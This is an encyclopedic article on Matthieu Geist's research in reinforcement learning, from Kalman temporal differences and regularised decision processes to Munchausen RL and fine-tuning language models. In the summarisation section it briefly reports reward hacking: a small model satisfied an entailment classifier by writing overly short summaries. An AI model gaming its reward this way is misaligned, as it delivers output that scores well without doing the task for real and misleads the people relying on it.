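# Matthieu Geist: a career in reinforcement learning, from Metz to Google DeepMind and Cohere

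## Doctorate and academic posts in Lorraine, 2003 to 2018

Matthieu Geist is a French applied mathematician who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions through trial and error, using numerical rewards. He trained as an engineer at the French engineering school Supélec from 2003 to 2006, completed his doctorate in Metz in 2009, and taught at Supélec and its successor from 2010. According to a 2021 biography, *Matthieu Geist*, he became a full professor at Université de Lorraine in September 2017 and went on secondment to Google Brain in Paris a year later. In 2024 he moved to Cohere, a company that builds language models, and he is now a principal scientist at Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies machine learning to animal communication.

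### Basic concepts

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses actions in an environment. After each action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, often partly at random, and returns a number called the reward. Geist's doctoral thesis, *Optimisation des chaînes de production dans l’industrie sidérurgique* (2009), gives the example of a robot in a maze. The robot gets no instructions for leaving, only a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside and 0 when it gets out, so the shortest route earns the highest total.

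A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, usually a probability distribution over the possible actions. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Geist works with a discounted total, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

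V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

Early rewards therefore weigh more than late ones, and the sum stays finite. Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the immediate reward and the value of the next state s′:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

A second version of the equation describes the best possible policy and takes the maximum over actions at each step. Its solution is especially convenient as a Q-function, which gives a value to each action in each state, because the agent then only has to pick the action with the highest value.

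In a small maze, a program can store one value per state and solve the Bellman equation exactly. Most real systems have too many states for that, so the program uses a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network, and looks for parameters that make the equation hold as nearly as possible. The Bellman residual is the amount by which an estimate fails to satisfy the equation, averaged over all the states that might come next. A program that has seen only one transition can compute only the one-sample version, r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the difference between the two caused Geist a good deal of trouble.

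### An industrial thesis

The steelmaker ArcelorMittal funded Geist's thesis under a CIFRE contract, a French arrangement for doctoral research inside a company. He defended it on 9 November 2009 at Université Paul Verlaine in Metz. Jean-Claude Vivalda of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, directed the thesis, and Gabriel Fricout of ArcelorMittal Research supervised the industrial side. The co-director was Olivier Pietquin, who taught at Supélec. In his acknowledgements, Geist credits Pietquin with showing him, while he was still an engineering student, that research was fun. One of the two reviewers was Rémi Munos, who later co-authored work on language models with Geist. Geist wrote all thirteen papers that he lists from those years with Pietquin and Fricout.

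ArcelorMittal's steel passes through many stages in several plants, under metallurgical, logistical and environmental constraints, and the best setting for each stage alone may not be the best for the whole process. Classical control theory mostly assumes that engineers can write down equations for the system, and often that these are linear. The project could not rely on either assumption. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward and a record of interactions, but production data cost money, so the method had to learn from few observations. It also had to track changes in the value function it was estimating, which occur as machines wear and whenever the agent improves its policy.

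### Kalman Temporal Differences

Geist's answer was Kalman Temporal Differences, or KTD. The Kalman filter is a method from signal processing for tracking a hidden, possibly drifting quantity through noisy and indirect measurements. Geist recast the estimation of values in these terms. The hidden quantity is the set of parameters θ of the value function, and the measurements are the rewards. The Bellman equation links them, since the reward on a step should equal the value of the state left behind minus the discounted value of the state reached:

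θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ

rᵢ = V(sᵢ) − γV(sᵢ₊₁) + nᵢ

The first line lets the parameters drift at random. In the second, the noise n covers both the randomness of the transitions and the chosen formula's error in representing the true values.

The filter keeps an estimate of the parameters and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it increases the variance to allow for drift, predicts the reward from the current estimate, and subtracts the prediction from the observed reward to get the prediction error. It then moves the estimate by this error times a gain and reduces the variance. The gain is the covariance between the error in the parameters and the prediction error, divided by the variance of the prediction error. The estimate therefore moves further when it is more uncertain.

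A system with a single state illustrates the arithmetic. The state leads back to itself, each step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The estimate V starts at 0 with variance 100, the noise variance is 1 and there is no drift. The predicted reward is V − 0.9V = 0.1V, which is initially 0, so the actual reward of 1 gives an error of 1. The covariance is 0.1 × 100 = 10, the variance of the reward error is 0.1² × 100 + 1 = 2, and the gain is 10 / 2 = 5. The estimate therefore rises to 5, and its variance falls to 100 − 5² × 2 = 50.

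| Update | Predicted reward | Error | Gain | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 |

After n updates the estimate is 10n / (n + 1), so it takes nine updates to reach 9, because the initial guess of 0 slows it. Geist proved that, if the distributions are Gaussian, KTD minimises the sum of the squared one-sample residuals plus a penalty for moving away from the initial estimate. A larger initial variance weakens the penalty.

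The filter can compute all these quantities exactly when the formula for the values is linear. Neural networks and the maximum in the second Bellman equation break the linearity, and the maximum does not have a derivative everywhere. Geist therefore used the unscented transform. For p parameters, it picks 2p + 1 points around the current estimate, passes each through the equation and computes averages and covariances from the results. This gave him KTD-Q, which directly estimates the values of the best policy. As far as he knew, it was the first method of its kind to track variances as well as averages. Its computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters, while that of the simplest methods grows in proportion to the number. But KTD-Q also estimates how uncertain each value is, which helps the agent decide when to try something new and when to rely on what it has learned.

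KTD coincides with an existing method, Gaussian process temporal differences, when the formula is linear and there is no drift, as Geist himself points out. He added the treatment of drift and non-linear cases.

KTD also had a flaw. It squares one-sample residuals, so when transitions are random, its objective includes an extra term, the variance of the discounted value of the next state. KTD can reduce this term by estimating values for the possible next states that are closer together than the true values. Suppose that state A gives no reward and leads with equal probability to B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or to C, which gives a reward of 0 and ends it. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0, but the values that minimise the squared one-sample residuals over many runs are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

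Geist traced the bias to the assumption that the noise is white, or independent from one step to the next. The total reward that follows a visit to a state differs from the state's value by a random deviation. When the Bellman equation is written for these actual totals, the noise at each step is the deviation at the current state minus γ times the deviation at the next. Neighbouring steps share a deviation, so their noise is correlated, or "coloured". He took this noise model from the work on Gaussian processes and fitted it into a Kalman filter by making the filter estimate the noise as well, which requires two extra hidden quantities. The extended method in effect fits the values to the total rewards that followed each state, which removes the bias.

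Geist acknowledges in the thesis that the remedy has limits. It assumes that the deviations at different states are independent, which he calls a very strong hypothesis and generally a false one. Coloured noise also gives the filter a memory of the path it has followed, which causes difficulty with off-policy data, meaning data generated by a policy other than the one being trained. KTD-Q learns from such data. Geist devised a weighted variant to address the problem, but it did not solve it.

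The last experiment returned to the steelworks, where some plants produce gas and others consume it. Operators can burn off a surplus, buy gas from an outside network, route it between plants or store it, within limits on flow, power and energy content. They aim to maximise long-term profit as supply and demand change. Geist built a simulator of such a network and compared his algorithms with others close to industrial practice. His performed better, but the others essentially maximised immediate reward, so the result supports long-term planning at least as much as it supports the Kalman filter.

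### Teaching posts and doctoral students

Geist took a permanent teaching and research post at Supélec's Metz campus in early 2010, a few months after his doctoral defence. He kept it when the school merged with Centrale Paris in 2015 to form CentraleSupélec. Geist (2016) looks back on this period in his habilitation, *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, which he defended at Université Lille 1 in February 2016. The habilitation is the French degree above the doctorate that qualifies its holder to direct research. Pietquin, by then a professor at Lille and still a close collaborator, sat on the jury. Bruno Scherrer of INRIA had also become a close collaborator.

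Geist co-supervised four doctoral students in these years. Senthilkumar Chandramohan (2009 to 2012) worked on simulated users for dialogue systems, Edouard Klein (2010 to 2013) on inverse reinforcement learning, and Lucie Daubigney (2010 to 2013) on uncertainty in interactive systems. Bilal Piot (2011 to 2014) studied learning from expert demonstrations and later wrote with Geist about language models, as did Munos.

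### Scarce human data: the case of spoken dialogue

Much of this work concerned machines that interact with people, a task Geist describes as controlling a system whose dynamics are a human being. In a telephone service that recommends restaurants, for example, the state records what the caller seems to want (area, price, type of food) and how confident the system is that it understood each item. The system can ask a question, ask for confirmation or propose a restaurant, and what happens next depends on the caller. The only informative reward comes at the end and depends on how well the proposal fits the request.

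Such data are expensive to collect and annotate. The system also can't experiment freely, because callers lose patience with odd questions. Researchers had mostly turned to simulated users, but simulators introduce modelling errors whose effects were poorly understood. Geist and his colleagues proposed to learn instead from a small set of recorded dialogues, such as ones in which a hidden human operator had played the machine. This requires methods that need little data and can learn off-policy. They also applied KTD to the problem, in work that *Geist, Matthieu*, ML Anthology's list of his publications, dates to 2011, with Pietquin as first author and Chandramohan as third. Most of KTD's strengths were useful for dialogue: it needs little data, its measure of uncertainty can keep exploration cautious, and it can adapt to users who change their habits as they get to know the system. The results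 were good, though Geist acknowledges that the experiments still relied on simulated users, largely because this made the learned policies easier to evaluate.

### Imitation and the effect of an action

For some tasks, nobody can write down a reward. A European project called Ilhaire wanted an avatar to laugh at the right moments in a person's company. It was hopeless to define success in numbers, but a human could easily take the avatar's place and show what to do. Imitation learning starts from such demonstrations. The simplest approach treats them as a classification problem, in which the program predicts the expert's action from the state. Geist objects that this discards all the information in the data about where each action leads, and he argues that in control the effect of a decision matters more than the decision itself.

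Inverse reinforcement learning takes the effects into account. It looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, and the program then learns to maximise that reward. The problem is ambiguous because if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Researchers usually addressed this by searching for a reward whose best policy produced trajectories similar to the expert's. Most such methods had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, and many needed a simulator to do it, both of which were impractical with a human in the loop.

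With Klein, Piot and Pietquin, Geist found a shortcut. A classifier typically gives each action a score and picks the highest, which is also how an agent uses a Q-function. One can therefore train a classifier on the expert's choices, treat its scores q as if they were Q-values and run the Bellman equation backwards to recover a reward:

R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[max q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over the next action a′.

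A regression then extends these rewards to situations outside the data. The procedure takes one classification and one regression. The resulting reward must still be optimised, but only once.

In 2013, Piot, Geist and Pietquin examined whether estimating a reward is worthwhile when plain classification can also be used to imitate an expert. In theory, classification looked better because its error bound has fewer terms and holds for any reward, including the expert's true one, whereas the bound for inverse reinforcement learning covers only the estimated reward. In experiments on randomly generated decision problems, classification did best on average when the hidden reward was informative throughout. Inverse reinforcement learning did better when the reward was sparse, so that good behaviour required looking far ahead, and when the researchers disturbed the system's dynamics. These results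 support Geist's claim about effects mainly for tasks where consequences are distant or surroundings change, and much less for tasks that reward each step separately.

A later method combines the two approaches by training a classifier and penalising it if the reward implied by its scores is complicated. It generally outperformed both in tests, but it had no theoretical guarantee and remained sensitive to changes in the dynamics.

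### Estimating values or optimising the policy

KTD and related methods estimate values and derive a policy from them. Other methods adjust the policy directly to raise its mean value over a range of starting states. A policy gradient method, for example, computes which change in the policy's parameters would raise expected reward fastest and takes a small step in that direction. Geist contributed to both approaches in these years, and the question of which to prefer recurs in his work. He and Scherrer showed that, if mixtures of permitted policies are also permitted, any local maximum of the mean value comes with a guarantee on how far it can fall short of the best policy. Geist adds that the policies in common use do not meet this condition.

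In the same text he argues for minimising the residual of the Bellman optimality equation. The standard methods repeatedly apply an approximate version of the exact solution procedure, and their error bound contains a factor of 2γ / (1 − γ)², compared with 2 / (1 − γ) for the residual. When γ is 0.99, these factors are 19,800 and 200. He notes that the errors they multiply are hard to compare, but the difference in the factors seemed a good reason to pursue the idea.

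Soon afterwards, Geist, Piot and Pietquin compared the two aims directly in *Faut-il minimiser le résidu de Bellman ou maximiser la valeur moyenne?* The full paper appeared in 2017 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Is the Bellman Residual a Bad Proxy?* To make the comparison fair, they searched a space of policies in both cases and changed only the criterion. One search maximised the mean value, and the other minimised the residual of the policy's value function. They ran both on randomly generated decision problems designed to vary the concentrability coefficient. This number measures the mismatch between the states on which a method keeps its errors small and the states that matter for good behaviour.

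The residual was generally a poor substitute for the real objective. A policy could nearly satisfy the equation on the states that counted in the average and still perform badly. Maximising the mean value did not seem to have this problem. The finding applies most directly to KTD-Q, which minimises a residual of the same equation, and less to the versions of KTD that only evaluate a fixed policy.

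Geist and colleagues acknowledged that theory favoured the residual, even though it had fared worse in their comparison. Their analysis gave it a better performance bound than the only one known for the mean value, and better than those of the standard approximate methods. They still thought that maximising the mean value directly was more likely to lead to robust and efficient algorithms, but admitted that nobody yet had a good theoretical explanation of why it worked.

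## Google Brain in Paris and the case for regularisation, 2018 to 2022

Geist joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, as a research scientist in September 2018. According to his Earth Species Project profile, he was one of the group's first members in France. Pietquin was also at Google Brain by 2019. In 2020, Geist published four papers with Nino Vieillard, who was at both Google Brain and Université de Lorraine. In ML Anthology's list, Geist's first paper with Johan Ferret dates from 2020, and his first with Olivier Bachem, Léonard Hussenot and Robert Dadashi from 2021. Scherrer stayed in Lorraine but continued to co-author papers with Geist.

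### A general theory of regularisation

By this time, many successful reinforcement learning algorithms used regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too certain or changing too abruptly. Soft actor-critic, for example, gives the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each new policy can move from the previous one. Researchers had derived these algorithms from different principles and analysed them separately, if at all. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin argued that many of them are versions of one scheme.

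A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of an environment: its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The scheme subtracts a penalty Ω inside the Bellman equation for the best policy:

V(s) = max over π of [Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))], where q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Without Ω, the agent does best by always taking the action with the highest value. Ω is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so exactly one mix of actions gives the maximum. This reduces the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because with a reward of zero everywhere, only the policy with the lowest penalty is now optimal.

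The most important case for Geist's later work uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is τ KL(π‖μ), where μ is a reference policy and the temperature τ sets the strength of the pull towards it. In each state, the agent then maximises

Σₐ π(a) [q(a) − τ ln(π(a)/μ(a))].

At the best mix, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise this total. The quantity in square brackets must therefore be the same for every action. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives a policy proportional to the reference times an exponential of the value:

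π(a) = μ(a) exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b μ(b) exp(q(b)/τ).

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. The table gives the probability of choosing the better action for two reference policies, one that chooses both actions equally often and one that chooses the better action only 10% of the time.

| Temperature τ | Even reference | Reference with 10% on the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
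| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

A poor reference can keep the agent on the worse action most of the time if the temperature is high, but at a low temperature the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the values.

Geist and colleagues showed that the regularised equation keeps the properties that the standard solution methods depend on. Each exact update still multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. But a fixed penalty changes the problem, so the regularised policy may yield less reward than the best one. With two actions, an even reference, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their bound on this loss is 0.1 × ln 2 / 0.01, or about 6.9, compared with a highest possible total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

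TRPO and several related algorithms avoid this drawback by using the previous policy as the reference. The penalty disappears once the policy stops changing, so the agent can still solve the original problem.

The theory did not explain why regularised algorithms performed so well. For a fixed penalty, Geist and colleagues obtained the same error bound as for unregularised methods. They suggested that more random policies might lower the concentrability coefficient, which measures the mismatch between state distributions, but left the question to later work. When the penalty used the previous policy as its reference, their bound added up the sizes of the errors made in each round, so an overestimate in one round could not offset an underestimate in another. An earlier analysis of dynamic policy programming, one such algorithm, had allowed errors to cancel.

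The framework was still in use in 2025, when *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* applied it to problems in which the agent can't observe the full state. Geist also worked on robust reinforcement learning, which prepares a policy for errors in the assumed rewards or dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which followed a 2021 paper he wrote with Esther Derman and Shie Mannor, treats such robustness as equivalent to a form of regularisation. From 2020 he published regularly with Julien Pérolat, Mathieu Laurière and Romuald Élie on mean-field games, which model very large populations by having each agent respond to the average behaviour of the rest.

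### Averaging out errors

*Leverage the Average* (2020), which Geist wrote with Vieillard, Tadashi Kozuno, Scherrer, Pietquin and Munos, offered a better explanation of why a KL penalty helps. Suppose that the agent starts from an even policy and uses its latest policy as the reference in each round. The KL formula multiplies that policy by exp(q/τ), and the next round multiplies the result by another such factor. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

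exp((q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/τ).

The agent therefore acts on the sum of all its past value estimates, whereas an unregularised agent acts only on the latest one. Acting on the sum is equivalent to acting on the average with a temperature that falls as k grows.

A choice between two actions shows the difference. The first action is truly better by 1, but the agent's estimates of this advantage are noisy. With τ = 1, the KL formula gives these probabilities:

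| Round | Estimated advantage | Average so far | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 77% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.07 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 98% |

An unregularised agent would switch to the wrong action after the second round. The regularised agent only becomes a little less confident.

In a full problem, each round's estimate also feeds into the next through the Bellman equation, and each update brings a new error, from sampling or from the limits of the neural network. The paper's main theorem covers this case. After k rounds, the gap between the best possible values and those of the current policy is at most

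2/(1 − γ) × |average error| + 4/(1 − γ)² × (r_max + τ ln A)/k,

where the average runs over the errors of all k rounds, and its size is the largest over all states and actions. A is the number of actions and r_max the largest reward in absolute terms. The corresponding bound for unregularised value iteration adds up the sizes of the errors, giving the latest ones most weight, and grows with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ). A similar saving had once attracted Geist to the Bellman residual.

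In their NeurIPS meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020), the organisers singled out this improvement as a significant result. But the second term of the bound shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at least 40,000/k after k rounds, while the gap cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for the first 400 rounds.

The benefit also depends on the errors averaging out. If they are independent and centred on zero, their average tends towards zero and the values converge to the best ones. But averaging does not remove the error if a network persistently overestimates the same action. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that applies the KL formula exactly in every round. Each policy in the formula depends on the one before it, so an agent with neural networks would have to store every network it had used. In practice,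 it trains a second network to approximate the new policy, which introduces errors that the theorem does not cover. The paper acknowledged that, for this reason, its analysis did not extend to deep reinforcement learning. In the NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer wanted more experiments on this gap and pointed out that it should be possible to compute the regularised policy exactly when there are only a few actions.

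### Munchausen reinforcement learning

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found a way to apply the formula exactly with a deep network. They replaced the reward r with

r + ατ ln π(a|s),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the agent pays a small penalty for actions that its current policy favours and a large one for actions that it considers poor. The agent in effect treats its own current opinion as evidence, and the name refers to Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

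The extra term acts as a hidden KL penalty. When α = 1, the network learns Q = q′ + τ ln π, where π is the previous policy and q′ is the value without the extra term. The agent's new policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), which equals π exp(q′/τ), as in the KL formula. Because the Q-network already includes the previous policy, the agent doesn't need to store it. When α is below 1, the hidden penalty is part KL and part entropy. The bound from *Leverage the Average* applies directly when α = 1, and a companion theorem covers the other cases.

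The term also widens the action gap, the difference in estimated value between the best action and the others, so small errors less often change which action looks best. Without errors, it eventually multiplies the gap of a comparable entropy-regularised problem by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 19 when α is 0.9. A wider gap alone is not enough to improve performance. On the game Asterix, an older method called advantage learning widened the gap even more but scored about 13,000 points, compared with 15,000 for a standard agent and 20,000 for the Munchausen agent.

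Vieillard and colleagues tested the idea on 60 Atari games, a standard benchmark at the time. They added the term to DQN, the deep network that had made Q-learning popular, and to IQN, which estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the mean. They called the results M-DQN and M-IQN. Each agent trained on every game three times, for 200 million frames per run. After tuning the settings on a few games, the researchers used the same ones for all 60. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human.

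| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| M-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| M-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

C51 also estimates distributions, and Rainbow adds improvements to it. In 2020, M-IQN set a record for agents trained without massively distributed computing. Vieillard and colleagues did not claim to compete with systems such as Agent57, which used about 10 billion frames.

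M-DQN beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games, but this comparison overstates the effect of the Munchausen term, because M-DQN also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). When Vieillard and colleagues changed only DQN's optimiser, from RMSProp to Adam, it improved so much that it rivalled C51. Adding an entropy bonus to that agent brought no further gain, but adding the Munchausen term did. Comparing M-IQN with IQN isolates the term better, because the two agents shared their other settings. M-IQN beat IQN on 40 games, with a median improvement of 8.7%.

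NeurIPS reviewers gave *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scores of 7, 7, 5 and 5. According to the meta-review, the main remaining doubts concerned the significance of the theory. The method is also exact only when there are few enough actions to compute all their probabilities, so it can't be applied exactly to robots that can set a joint to any angle. *Implicitly Regularized RL with Implicit Q-values* (Vieillard, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2022) took up this limitation.

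### Testing the implementation choices

The effect of the optimiser illustrates the wider problem that published algorithms often differ in many details besides the idea under test. Geist joined a large Google Brain team to measure how much such details matter. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021 as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* An actor-critic method trains one network to represent the policy and another to estimate its values. "On-policy" means the agent learns from data that its current policy has just produced.

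The team sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design and regularisation. In each experiment, they varied the choices in one group at random and kept the others at settings known to work. Varying every choice at random would have produced mostly agents that learned nothing, and varying one at a time would have missed interactions. They trained each combination three times and took the median score. For each option, they looked at the 95th percentile of these scores, roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 combinations.

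Some rarely reported details had large effects. Shrinking the initial weights in the last layer of the policy network raised performance on the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, by 66%. With these smaller weights, the robot's first actions hardly depended on what it observed. Rescaling the observations was essential on four of the five robots.

By contrast, the team tried explicit regularisation with entropy bonuses and several KL penalties and constraints, and found no significant benefit except on one robot, HalfCheetah. The gain there hardly depended on how tight the constraint was, which suggested that it came from a strong penalty early in training.

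This result counts against adding a KL penalty by default, but not against keeping policies close together. The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that this limit made the KL penalty redundant, and that careful initialisation did the same for the entropy bonus. In a separate comparison, the two methods without such a limit performed worst on all five robots. The study did not test Munchausen agents or Atari games.

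### The KL penalty in language models

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or piece of a word. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which is kept fixed. β acts as the temperature, and the ideal model's probabilities are proportional to the original model's times exp(reward/β). *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses learning with this type of objective. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), β helps make learning computationally feasible in much the same way as a wide action gap does.

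The averaging argument does not justify this penalty, because the argument applies only when the reference moves with the policy. A fixed reference permanently changes the problem, and developers accept this because they want to preserve abilities of the original model or do not fully trust the reward. Geist and his co-authors also used a KL penalty in Nash learning from human feedback. PPO training often combines its limit on each update with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

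The case for the penalty is weaker when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 recipe, also omits it, because a rule-based checker does not become less reliable as the model changes.

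Checkers can still make mistakes, for example when a test suite accepts faulty code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with such noisy rewards, treating each answer as either good or bad. In the simplest version, the KL penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their original level, at a speed proportional to β and to the distance they have moved. The pull is the same whether training has made the answers better or worse, so the penalty limits the damage from a faulty checker but also limits improvement under a reliable one.

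## Fine-tuning language models at Google, 2023 to 2024

On 20 April 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep pace with competitors. Geist's first two papers on language models appeared that June. He wrote them with colleagues from his Brain years, including Vieillard and Bachem, and in both they trained a model on text it had generated itself.

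The standard way to fit a language model to people's wishes was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives each answer y a single score r(y). They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

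P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

The difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 0.69 means about two times in three. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

### Checking summaries against their source

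Human judgements are expensive, and developers need new ones for each task. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an existing classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. The language model wrote a whole summary, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article entailed it. Because a model can also avoid false statements by saying very little, a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point.

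The main tests used XSum, a collection of 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary. That sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so models trained on XSum learn to add unsupported details. The team compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training, and with supervised training on only the examples that passed the classifier. For each method, three people rated each of 100 summaries.

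| Training of the 11-billion-parameter model | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Covers the main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

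The first column makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because the classifier that produced those scores also supplied the reward. The raters were much stricter, but they found about twice as many supported summaries as before. Of 39 summaries they still rejected, 28 contained small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. One called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these, so training with its reward could not correct them.

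Results also depended on model size. A version with 220 million parameters learned to satisfy the classifier by writing summaries half as long as the originals, an example of reward hacking. Roit and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier RLHF model on summaries of Reddit posts. The classifier passed 99.4% of their summaries and 94.6% of the RLHF model's. They used only automatic measures for this comparison, which favours a model trained on one of those measures.

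### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, that is cheaper to run, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from a fixed set of texts written by the teacher or by people. When it writes on its own, each word depends on the words it has already written, so one early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training. Such mistakes are common in long answers. A student that gets 1% of words wrong, independently each time, makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-word answers.

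Researchers in imitation learning knew this problem from robots that drift off an expert's path. They let the learner act and asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied this method to text in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next word at each position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every word, whereas the entailment reward comes only after the whole answer.

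A small student model can't fully match its teacher, so what it learns depends on how the difference between them is measured. The usual measure, forward KL divergence, heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to words the teacher might use. The student may then spread its probability too widely and produce poor text. Reverse KL penalises the student for favouring words that are unlikely under the teacher, which tends to improve quality but reduces variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

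The team used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77, 250 and 800 million. On average, the gains in the students' scores from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times as large as those from the usual methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. For general instruction-following, its advantage was 2 percentage points on one broad benchmark and 1 on another. The method combines easily with reinforcement learning because both use the student's own output, and the team used the combination to reduce unsupported statements.

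On-policy distillation became much more prominent in 2025, when the Qwen team at Alibaba used it to train reasoning models. The AI company Thinking Machines built on Agarwal and colleagues' work in its post *On-Policy Distillation*, which cites the Qwen team's figures for a model already trained on fixed teacher texts. That model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation requires a strong teacher model, and the 1,800 hours do not include training one.

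Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler setting and raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that achieving the same gain by training on more fixed examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating the examples is counted.

By 2026, researchers were using several teachers at once. *MOPD-Router* (2026) studies how to choose among them and cites Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which used on-policy distillation across several subject areas. In other variants, a model is its own teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examine when on-policy distillation fails. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes training on fixed teacher texts as the dominant approach.

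Geist co-authored two related papers in 2024. *MusicRL*, with Geoffrey Cideron as first author, used human preferences to train a music generator. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, led by Markus Wulfmeier, applied inverse reinforcement learning, which Geist had studied in Metz, to language models.

### One score per answer

RLHF, the entailment method and many other forms of reinforcement learning give each answer a single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) questioned this practice in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2024. Munos is the first of its 18 authors and Piot the last, and Geist is one of nine listed as equal contributors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues, who were outside the group, with first studying Nash learning, and Munos and colleagues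 with analysing a version with a KL penalty.

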